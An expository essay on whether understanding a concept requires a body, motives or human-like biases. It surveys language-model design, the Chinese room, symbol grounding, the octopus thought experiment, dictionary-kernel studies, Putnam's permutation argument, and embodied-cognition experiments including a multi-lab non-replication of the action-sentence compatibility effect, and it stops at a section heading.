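# Whether understanding a concept requires a body, motives and human-like biases

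## What it would mean to understand a concept

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what something needs in order to understand a concept. Some hold that understanding requires a body, or needs and motives, or the particular habits humans have when sorting the world into categories. Others hold that anything that uses a concept competently understands it, whatever it is made of. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) traces one strand of this debate to Aristotle, who wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and to Plato, who held that we could think before we had senses or a body.

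Suppose someone spills boiling water on their hand and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot tells them to hold the hand under cool running water, slip off any rings before the fingers swell, leave blisters alone, and see a doctor if the burn is large or if the skin has turned white and stopped hurting. The advice is sound, and the last part depends on a fact about pain that many people don't know, that the deepest burns can hurt less than shallow ones. But the chatbot has no skin and has never felt heat. Does it understand "pain"? One person will say it can't, because it has never felt what the word stands for, while another will say its advice shows that it does. The two may agree on every fact about how the chatbot works and still give different answers, because they disagree about what understanding requires.

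The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the usual design in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or bits of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adjusts the vectors based on the earlier text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. Finally, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, using an automatic procedure that tunes its billions of parameters to improve its predictions. Then they train it further to follow instructions, to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer and, in many models, to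 write out intermediate steps first. Many leading systems are also multimodal, which means they take in images or sound as well as text, and developers connect them to tools such as web search. "The chatbot" can therefore refer to different systems. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review, Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask anyone who makes a claim about machine understanding to specify whether they mean the trained network alone, the network with its tools, or the network together with the person prompting it. The distinction matters here because the advice about the burn might come from the network's parameters or from a first-aid page it had just looked up.

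### Four concepts and some terms

A *concept* is a mental or computational capacity to sort things into a kind and draw inferences about that kind. Someone who has the concept "cup" can tell cups from plates, and can also work out that a cup with a hole in the bottom won't hold tea. *Understanding* is harder to define, and Keller and Eisenmann note that no definition is universally accepted. Chen and colleagues start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together, which implies that understanding comes in degrees. They find that accounts quickly diverge beyond that point. *Behavioural competence* is a neutral name for the part no one disputes, which is reliably correct use of a concept in classifying, inferring, explaining and acting, whatever produces it. The chatbot has a fair amount of behavioural competence with "pain", and the question is whether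 understanding requires anything more.

What it takes to understand a concept may depend on the concept. "Red" is sensory, and people ordinarily learn it by looking. "Cup" is closely tied to action, since much of what most people know about cups is how to grip, fill and tip them. "Pain" names a feeling. "Cruel" is evaluative, and philosophers call it a *thick* concept because it both describes an act and condemns it. Someone could accept that a machine might understand "cup" from descriptions but doubt that it could understand "pain" or "cruel" that way. Chalmers thinks it plausible that sensory representation is part of the concept "red", but much less plausible that it is part of the concept "two". The claim that concepts need bodies could therefore be true of "red" and false of "two".

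"Body" also has two senses here. *External embodiment* is having a body that senses and acts on its surroundings, and a robot arm with a camera has some of it. *Internal embodiment* is the continuous tracking and regulating of one's own bodily or internal state, as in hunger or fatigue. A person lying still in a dark, quiet room makes little use of external embodiment but still tracks and regulates their internal state. A *motive* is a state that moves whoever has it towards some outcomes and away from others, as the pain of a burn makes people pull their hand back. A *human-like bias* is a tendency, shared by most people, to attend to some features and ignore others when generalising from examples. A child who learns "cup" from one blue mug will usually apply the word to a white mug and not to a blue plate, although the one example doesn't rule out the plate.

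A separate question is whether understanding requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, urges researchers to define language understanding without consciousness. He compares it to parsing, since picking out the nouns and verbs in a sentence is a mechanical operation and few people think a program needs experiences to do it. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but that some recent authors think the conscious experience of imagining is essential to it. For example, most people who know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth feel that they understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The disagreement is over whether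 they do understand it better or the fact has merely become vivid to them. Trott's approach is riskier for a concept like "pain" than for one like "cup", because feeling is exactly what the sceptic thinks the chatbot lacks, and defining understanding without it assumes that the sceptic is wrong.

### What "requires" can mean

Most of the debate depends on which of three things "requires" means. A body or a motive might be a *constitutive* requirement, meaning that it is part of what understanding is and nothing could understand without it. It might be a *developmental* requirement, which some kinds of learners need in order to acquire understanding but others might not. Or it might only help by making learning faster or performance better.

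These claims need different evidence, and "red" shows how easily people pass from one to another. If psychologists proved that no child fully grasps "red" without seeing red things, they would have discovered something about children. Chalmers considers a human born with no working senses, including bodily senses. He thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, but he also thinks this leaves the question wide open for other possible thinkers, including AI systems. Aquinas took a similar position. He taught that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, but he made an exception for angels.

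Nearly everyone would say that a woman who goes blind after forty years of normal sight still understands "red". If she does, then working eyesight is not part of understanding it. A defender of the constitutive claim could still argue that she must once have been able to see, or must still be able to picture the colour. Chalmers treats these as separate theses, and her case refutes neither of them. It also doesn't show whether she could have acquired the concept without sight.

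Image input can improve a language model's performance without being necessary for understanding. If a model gives better advice about paint after developers add image input, it could still have had some grasp of "red" before. A lack of improvement wouldn't settle the question either. Chalmers reports that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had equal or very similar scores on standardised tests such as law school exams. This result is compatible with the view that seeing red is part of understanding "red", because on that view two systems could give identical answers even if only one of them understood.

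Chalmers takes a middle position. He argues that a thinker without senses could possess the concepts "red" or "painful" only incompletely, by deferring to other people's use of the word or by grasping the mathematical structure of the colours. Experience would then be part of what it is to understand such a concept fully, but not partially, which is a weaker claim than either side usually makes.

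Chen and colleagues discuss a case closer to the burn, taken from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is. The remark seems to make the experience part of the understanding. On another reading they offer, the understanding consists in an internal model of love, and living through love may be the only way to build that model. Experience would then be needed to develop the understanding without being part of it, and the same could be argued for pain. The question is then whether a learner could build the model from something else, such as a very large number of written descriptions by people who have been hurt.

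Every human who understands anything also has a body, needs, and much the same biases as everyone else. Because these nearly always come together, studies of people can show what human understanding draws on, but they can't easily show which parts another kind of mind could do without. AI systems are useful evidence because they can have much of the competence without most of these other traits.

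### Three accounts of understanding

What counts as evidence also depends on how one defines understanding. In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022), the computer scientist Jared Moore distinguishes three accounts of understanding.

The first account, *understanding-as-mapping*, holds that understanding language means connecting its forms (sounds, letters) with meanings outside them. Moore counts John Searle among its supporters. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment describes a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without knowing any. On this account, evidence that a chatbot understands "pain" would have to show the right link between the word and actual pains, so test scores are irrelevant. Trott calls the strict version "axiomatic rejection" and points out that if a language model by definition cannot understand, any test it passes must be a bad test, including those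 that teachers and psychologists have long accepted for people. Moore rejects the account because he doesn't believe that what we mean is separate from how we use words.

*Understanding-as-reliability* treats understanding as a question of whether one agent can count on another to respond in the expected way. Behaviour is the evidence, and the internals don't matter. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, is a famous early version of this idea. Trott, who leans towards this view, calls it the "duck test". Its practical weakness is that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then found that certain words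 in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict the right one. When they changed the test to remove the clue, BERT did no better than guessing. That counts against the test more than against the account, because a defender of the account can fairly reply that BERT turned out not to be reliable.

Moore prefers *understanding-as-representation*, the view that an agent understands if a prompt leads it to reproduce an internal representation similar enough to the one intended. On this account, a person who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood. Neither has a thermostat, because its representation of temperature doesn't resemble a person's idea of it. To find evidence of understanding, researchers therefore have to examine an agent's internal states. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When it had to name the capital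 of the state that contains Dallas, researchers traced an internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. The equivalent for "pain" would be an internal state that links injury to distress, avoidance and the wish for relief roughly as the human concept does.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the last two accounts can disagree. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets only 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. Judged by score, the first program understands falling objects better, but judged by internal workings the second does, since its formula captures how distance depends on time. Someone who judges understanding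 by reliability can reach the same verdict by asking about a time that isn't in the table, which the first program can't answer. So the two accounts often agree once the tests are varied enough, and the disagreement persists only for a system that performs well everywhere by means quite unlike ours.

Moore concludes that reliability is necessary for understanding and the right kind of representation is sufficient. He accepts that in daily life we check only reliability. If Alisha writes that she is unhappy and Bowen asks her why, she doesn't need to inspect his brain, because she can assume that he generalises as she does. Nobody can assume this of a chatbot, which may lack human biases such as the one towards cooing over babies. Moore makes human-like bias relevant partly by stipulation, since he says he is concerned with understanding *human* language, not every possible form of understanding.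 He also sets no threshold for "similar enough". Taken strictly, his two conditions don't settle whether a machine that used "cruel" faultlessly by alien means would understand the word, because it would meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, so a representation presumably has to guide behaviour before it is sufficient for understanding.

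### A divided field

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of natural-language processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 people who answered, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, not only about the models of the time. Those who doubt that LLMs understand often give examples like the tickle, which a person understands because the word connects to a sensation, whereas an LLM can connect it only to more words. Many who think LLMs do understand point to their performance. Some add that a concept gets its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences and uses that ties it to other concepts, and that a model can learn this pattern from text.

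The models have improved enormously since then, but the dispute continues, partly because one side never regarded performance as the measure of understanding. In July 2026 Keller and Eisenmann called it premature to dismiss the idea that LLMs might understand. They attribute the dismissals to two mistakes, which are assuming that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing and treating cognition as something a system has either fully or not at all. A month later, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell explained why AI does not think or reason as humans do.

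In late September the journalist Sara Talpos published interviews in the magazine *Undark* with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on the series, Downes (2026) reports that most of them considered human and machine intelligence fundamentally different. Five interviews can't show how the 2022 split has moved. Downes, who writes on learning and technology, thinks the two are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from their physical makeup. He objects that the experts name differences without explaining them. For example, the linguist Emily Bender points to the way people attach meaning to words, but Downes finds no explanation of how people do this and suspects that the experts don't know.

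## Whether words need contact with the world to have meaning

Bender's point about the way people attach meaning to words belongs to an older argument about *grounding*, which is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about, so that it has meaning for the system itself. People learn "coconut" partly by handling and eating coconuts. A model trained only on text gets the word and the other words that tend to appear near it. The argument runs like this:

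1. A model trained only on text has access only to words and to the relations among them.
2. Relations among words can't settle what the words are about.
3. Nobody understands a word without some hold on what it is about.
4. So a model trained only on text doesn't understand its words.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, Searle imagined a man in a room who reads only English and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. A computer also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

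The *systems reply* holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders can say that this begs the question, since a process running in the man's head might understand things that he doesn't. Neither side can show that the other is wrong, and the reply doesn't explain where the system's grasp of meaning would come from.

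According to the *robot reply*, a computer's symbol for "hamburger" could get its meaning from a connection to hamburgers if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this conceded his main point, that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also thought the robot didn't help, because the camera's signals would reach the man in the Chinese room as more symbols, and the man could move the robot's arm without knowing he was doing so.

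The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew on Searle when he described the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, but he asked a narrower question. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Searle doubted that any program could understand, whereas Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could have a meaning of their own and not only the meaning that human readers give them. Harnad illustrated the problem with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes the learner looks up leads only to more strings of shapes. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying some symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight could then learn "zebra" from a description.

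Bender and Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models in 2020. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, although it has never encountered the things they write about.

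Bender and Koller expected the octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that is never found out, and its messages still seem to mean nothing to it. This version doesn't depend on the octopus making a mistake, but it makes no testable predictions. It relies on the intuition that patterns among words can't determine what the words refer to.

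### How many words need outside help

Harnad and several colleagues later asked how many words the learner would already need to know to learn the rest from the dictionary. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé et al., 2014), they treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", nobody can learn either word from the dictionary alone, but a reader who already knows one can learn the other. The same is true of longer circles of definitions. The task is therefore to find the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every circle.

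They first removed every word that no definition used, then repeated this with the remaining definitions until they could remove no more. The remaining words, which they call the *kernel*, made up about a tenth of the dictionary and could define all the rest. Finding the smallest set of kernel words that can define all the others is much harder, because no known method solves such problems quickly in general. An optimisation program found exact answers for two dictionaries written for learners of English, and nearly optimal answers for two larger dictionaries after several days of computing.

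| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly optimal) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly optimal) |

In principle, then, someone who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 24,759 words in the Cambridge dictionary from definitions alone. Each dictionary has a huge number of these smallest sets, and they contain more than names for things one can see and touch. At least half of each set came from the *core* of the kernel, a large group of words that all help to define one another. People learn the core words early and use them often, but the words are about as abstract, on average, as those outside the kernel. The core words that ended up in the smallest sets were more abstract still. The core can't define the rest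 of the dictionary by itself, as *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) had already reported.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues probably underestimated how many words can't be learned from definitions alone, because they used only the first meaning of each word and treated definitions as unordered lists, leaving out grammar and small words such as "if" and "not". A reader who knew "dog", "bite" and "man" but had no grammar couldn't tell who bit whom. Their computation shows that a learner must get the meaning of some words from another source, but they acknowledge that they assumed this source is sensory and motor experience. If they are right, a machine might need direct experience for only a small part of its vocabulary.

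A language model's training text includes stories, arguments and instructions as well as definitions, so the model can learn from many more relations between words than the reader of a dictionary can. Whether this would help depends on how much a word's relations to other words determine its meaning.

### What relations can and can't settle

A system that knew only how similar each hue is to every other could not tell red from green. Suppose the hues are arranged evenly around a wheel, with red at the top, green a third of the way round and blue two thirds of the way round. If every hue moves a third of the way round, red takes green's place, green takes blue's and blue takes red's. Any two hues are exactly as similar as the two whose places they take, so the similarities alone don't identify which hue is which.

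Human colour space is irregular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so rotating the colours so that yellow took blue's place would give it the wrong lightness. Such irregularities rule out many rearrangements and may rule out all of them, in which case red could be identified by its position alone. Text supplies further clues, since writers mention red with blood and tomatoes and green with grass. Studies that Chalmers cites suggest that language models trained only on text recover much of the human arrangement of colours.

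But the clue about tomatoes helps only if "tomato" already refers to something in particular. The mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics. Newman replied that any structure can be found in some set of relations among objects, as long as there are enough objects. So someone who knew only the structure of the world would know little more than how many things it contained.

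Hilary Putnam later applied a related argument to whole languages. Any rule π that swaps objects with one another gives a new interpretation of a language, in which a name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to π(*x*). Every sentence keeps its truth value. For example, if π swaps a dog called Fido with the Eiffel Tower and leaves everything else alone, "Fido" now refers to the tower, and "dog" applies to the tower and to every dog except Fido, so "Fido is a dog" is still true. Adding more sentences doesn't rule out this absurd interpretation, because the swap reinterprets those too.

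Irregularities give red a position that no other hue could fill, which solves the problem of the colour wheel but not Putnam's, because his swap preserves every irregularity. So a system might learn a great deal from text about how words relate to one another, but something else has to connect the words to things. Putnam's problem applies to people too, since everything a person believes would be just as true after the same swap. A common answer is that causes connect words to things. On this view, "Fido" refers to the dog because the dog played a part in how people came to use the name. Putnam objected that a theory about causes is only more sentences to reinterpret. His critics replied that the causes themselves fix the reference, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. If they are right, the question for a language model is whether it has suitable causal links to the things its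 words are about.

### Four replies

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), question how much meaning depends on reference. They argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, and that language models probably capture important parts of that role. Their view has some merit. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. On this account, Putnam's swap doesn't change meaning, because it leaves every inference unchanged.

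Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the conceptual role account for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, but they don't think it works for words that stand for things in the world. Someone who asks for a coconut wants the fruit, and a theory of the word's meaning should account for that. Some defenders of conceptual role do so by counting perception and action as part of the role, so that recognising a coconut belongs to the meaning of "coconut". But then a model trained only on text has only part of the role. The reply gives good reason to credit such a model with some of the meaning of "coconut", and with rather more of the meaning of "and".

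According to the inherited-reference reply, words have to connect with things, but the speaker doesn't have to make the connection. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that a model's training text has a history. In their example, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses the name, because the people she learned it from were referring to him. If ants happened to trace the letters P-E-A-N-O in the sand, the marks would refer to nobody, because they would have no such history. A language model learns from text that people wrote about Peano, so in this respect it is more like Lucy than like the ants.

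Unlike the ants, Lucy also means to use the name as other people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) bases its main objection on this kind of intention. The same words can express different things, as "bank" can mean a riverside or a business, and on this view only the speaker's intention decides between them. The example of Peano shows that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but it doesn't show that they can do so without intending to. This seems to me the weak point in the comparison, though whether a model has anything like an intention depends on how it works inside, and giving it a camera wouldn't settle that. It also takes very little to inherit reference. A simple program that suggested "Peano" after "Giuseppe" would have the same kind of history, and nobody would say it understood the name.

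Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution requires more than a history of use. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that the problem concerns only *referential grounding*, which connects a representation with the thing it represents. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog isn't enough, because something still has to make the image about dogs. They set two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. They add this second condition because every effect carries information about its cause. It also explains how a representation can be wrong. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges, and certain illusions make them respond where there is no edge. That response is an error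 because evolution selected the cells for detecting real edges.

They argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. A long chain passing through human beings links burns to a model's parameters, just as one links ancient cities to most people's beliefs about them. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction, when developers reward accurate answers. This training might favour an internal state that helps a chatbot say, correctly, that the deepest burns can hurt less than shallow ones. If burns behaved differently, developers would have rewarded a different answer, so the facts about burns would have helped shape that state. They also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal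 states that encode the position of the pieces and affect which moves the models produce.

In a comment under a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning still enters a language model from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. The objection has some force where human raters reward whatever sounds right, since training would then select states for tracking what raters find convincing, but less where the reward depends on a fact the raters have checked. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, observes that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour, and he asks what the difference is. On this account there may be little difference in principle, which its defenders can accept because they don't claim that a grounded state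 amounts to understanding. They conclude that a model's states can be about coconuts, which leaves open whether the model understands anything about them.

Reto Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), denies that language models have a grounding problem. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a computer working on inner symbols, which would need something to give them meaning. In his view, the meaning of words in a natural language lies in the norms by which people use them, so they raise no such problem unless one starts from a doubtful theory of meaning. He sees no good reason to think that language models run on a private language of inner symbols either, and concludes that the problem doesn't arise for them. This removes the puzzle of how shapes acquire meaning, but a similar question arises about use. The norms for "salt" apply to what people do at the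 dinner table as well as to what they say. A person who talked sensibly about salt but passed the sugar whenever someone asked for it would not have mastered those norms. A text-only model can follow only the norms for talk.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers challenges a version of the argument that concerns thought in general, according to which language models don't think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He mainly disputes the claim that thought requires senses, but he also suggests that text input might count as a sense, if a sense is just a way of taking in information.

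Chalmers begins with the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, suspended in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. He perceives nothing, but Avicenna was sure that he would still affirm his own existence. The man has working senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images.

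Arithmetic is the easiest case. We can apparently imagine a being without senses judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that whatever we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be that thought has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all human thinking depends on some process that requires senses, and conclude that nothing without that process really thinks. Chalmers replies that a being which met every other condition for thinking would at least be "schminking", and that schminking would be as good as thinking in many ways. He then considers theories on which thought depends on the environment, the body, physical action or outside tools. He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts but much less plausible for all thoughts.

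He calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, and what we can imagine may not be possible, since people can imagine a thing without noticing what is wrong with it. Still, anyone who holds that all thought needs senses has to explain what the being that proves theorems is doing, if it isn't thinking.

According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could have logical and mathematical concepts, the concept of itself, and concepts such as "cause", "law", "object" and "truth". It could wonder whether other thinkers exist and form hypotheses about unknown quantities related by unknown laws. It probably couldn't fully possess sensory concepts such as "red", or action concepts such as "walking" and "dancing". It would have a mathematical conception of space, but not the one that comes from seeing things laid out around it. It couldn't think of Barack Obama himself, though it might form a description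 that happened to fit him.

Numbers are the items on this list least threatened by Newman's difficulty, because being the number two is arguably just a matter of position in a structure. Hypotheses about unknown quantities are less secure. If they concern only structure, almost any world with enough things in it would make them true. They are substantial only if the pure thinker's concepts of cause and law have content that doesn't come from structure alone. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have these concepts, but he offers no positive theory of what gives its thoughts their content.

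A being that could also read and write would be closer to a language model. Chalmers argues that it could come to think about Obama or water by reading about them, much as newspaper readers do. Its concept of water would even depend on its surroundings. Chalmers imagines two physically identical beings, one here and the other on a planet where the stuff that people call "water" has a different chemical makeup. Each would refer to the liquid that its own community writes about. Neither would fully grasp "red" or "painful". Experiments, including tests of what blind people know about colour, can help show how much of "red" someone can grasp without seeing it.

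Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't show that language models can't think, though he doesn't claim that they do. I think he is right about "two" and "cause". He concedes a good deal to the sceptic about "pain", since his view allows only a partial grasp of it.

### What kind of contact

Even if the grounding argument succeeds against all these replies, it would show only that a system needs some contact with the world beyond text, which is much less than a living body. Harnad asked for the ability to recognise the things that basic words stand for, which a machine with a camera and the right training could have. Bender and Koller add communicative intent, which means having something to convey. Searle doesn't help the case for embodiment either, because he thought that a robot with a camera and arms would understand no more than the man in the Chinese room.

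Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller doesn't gain any new ability to refer just because the robot moves. They take newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more seriously. Training in these systems links images and bodily states with the success of the robot's actions. Such a robot has external embodiment, but the grounding argument doesn't require it to get hungry or be harmed by its mistakes.

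Many leading chatbots already take in images and sound, so an argument about models trained only on text doesn't apply to them as it stands. Image input may not be enough, since training still has to make a model's internal states represent objects such as coconuts and not only patterns of pixels. But that requirement concerns how developers train the model, and a machine that never moves could meet it.

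## What human experiments show about bodies and concepts

Many psychologists believe that thinking of a cup partly re-runs earlier experiences of seeing, gripping and drinking from cups. If they are right, human concepts consist partly of sensory and motor activity. In that case, a system without senses or limbs might still connect its words to the world, but it could at best have a different kind of concept that gave the same answers.

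### From handling cups to thinking about them

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published the best-known version of this theory in 1999. When someone drinks from a cup, some neurons respond to its outline and colour, some to its warmth and weight, and others control the grip. Barsalou proposed that neurons in association areas, which receive signals from several senses, record whichever parts of this pattern the person attends to. As the person handles more cups, the records build up into what he called a *simulator*. Thinking of a cup means using these records to reactivate some of the original sensory and motor activity, a process he called *simulation*.

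A simulation in this sense needn't be a vivid image, and the person may not notice it. It changes with the situation, so someone washing a cup may simulate its slippery handle, while someone with cold hands may simulate its warmth. People can combine simulations to think of things they have never encountered, such as a cup made of chocolate. Barsalou included feelings and other inner experiences among the things people record, and his account relies on them to explain abstract concepts. If someone says there is a cup on the shelf, the listener can simulate the scene, look at the shelf and notice that the two match. On his account, the concept "true" draws on the experience of such matches.

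The main rival theory holds that the brain stores concepts in a format that isn't tied to any particular sense, so a person could learn by sight, touch or description that cups hold liquid and end up with the same knowledge. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) defend a view of this kind in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*. They accept that performing an action can teach someone a lot about it, but they think the resulting concept contains facts about the action (its goal, its tools, how long it takes) rather than the motor plans for carrying it out.

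Hybrid theories combine the two. According to the *hub-and-spoke* theory, sensory and motor areas (the spokes) store what a cup looks and feels like, and a hub near the front of the temporal lobes ties these together in a format of its own. Its supporters point to semantic dementia, a disease that damages this region and gradually destroys people's knowledge of things, whether they see them, hear them or read their names. Hybrid theories don't predict how much of a concept someone would have if they had always lacked one of the spokes.

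### Testing the motor system

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported one of the most cited findings in favour of simulation. They asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some described a movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others a movement away ("You handed the pen to Art"). To answer yes, people had to move their hand from a central button to one closer to their body or further away. They responded faster when the direction of their own movement matched the one in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, on an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds, and a further experiment found an effect of 170 milliseconds. Barsalou's theory can explain this *action-sentence compatibility effect*. If understanding the sentence means partly re-running the act of receiving a pen, the motor system has already begun to prepare a movement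 towards the body.

Two years later Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller looked for the same thing in the brain. The motor cortex has a rough map of the body, with separate areas for the tongue, fingers and feet. The researchers scanned people while they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick", and while they moved their tongue, fingers and feet. Words for leg actions raised activity in or near the area for moving the foot, and words for arm actions raised it in or near the area for moving the fingers.

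A scan can't show whether this activity helps the reader, so researchers also tried to influence it. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the arm area or the leg area shortly after a word appeared, and asked people whether it was a real word. Stimulating the arm area made people faster with arm words than with leg words, and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect. This suggests that the motor system can influence how people process words, but someone can recognise "kick" as a real word without thinking much about kicking. Vannuscorps and Caramazza add that other stimulation studies contradict one another and that the effects of a pulse spread beyond the area it targets.

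The compatibility effect has fared badly. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested it in 18 laboratories with 1,278 people, after publishing their methods and predictions in advance. Glenberg also took part, so both of the original researchers were on the team. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence, and a coloured square told them which way to move if it made sense. The team measured how long they took to lift their finger from the key. They had agreed beforehand to treat an effect of less than 50 milliseconds as negligible, and to count only one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier research. These are the average times, in milliseconds, for native speakers of English:

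| Sentence describes movement | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average time was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched. The statistical uncertainty was about half a percent either way, so the study would have detected an effect anywhere near the original 9%. No laboratory found a reliable effect. The six laboratories that tested non-native speakers got the same result, although the team discarded many more sentences there because of errors.

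Some defenders of embodied theories think the average conceals a split among participants. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, points out that in almost every laboratory the participants' scores formed two clusters, one on each side of zero. Perhaps some people showed the effect and others its reverse, because the procedure was complicated and the required direction could change with every sentence. But differences in the sentences' length could also have produced the clusters. Each person heard a given sentence in only one combination of direction and response. Response times were measured from the start of the recording, and recordings lasted between one and two seconds. So people whose longer sentences fell in the mismatching combinations would seem to show the effect, and people with the opposite list would seem to show its reverse. An exploratory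 analysis by Morey and colleagues suggested that differences between sentences explain part of the effect's unreliability.

Even a reliable effect might not show that people simulate what a sentence means. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that many of the test sentences end in words such as "to you" or "to Andy", so people may be reacting only to those final words. Cai, Qi and Fan (2025), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, reported a compatibility effect for sentences about other people. The effect reversed in one experiment when they primed readers with the recipient of the action. Readers may well switch perspectives like this, but a theory that allows the effect to go either way is hard to test unless researchers predict the direction beforehand.

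Morey and colleagues conclude that their result weakens one line of evidence but not the others, including the brain scans. That seems fair. The compatibility effect mattered because it was a simple behavioural sign that understanding a sentence engages the body. Without it, the case for the body's involvement depends more on how one interprets the scans.

### Whether the activity is part of understanding

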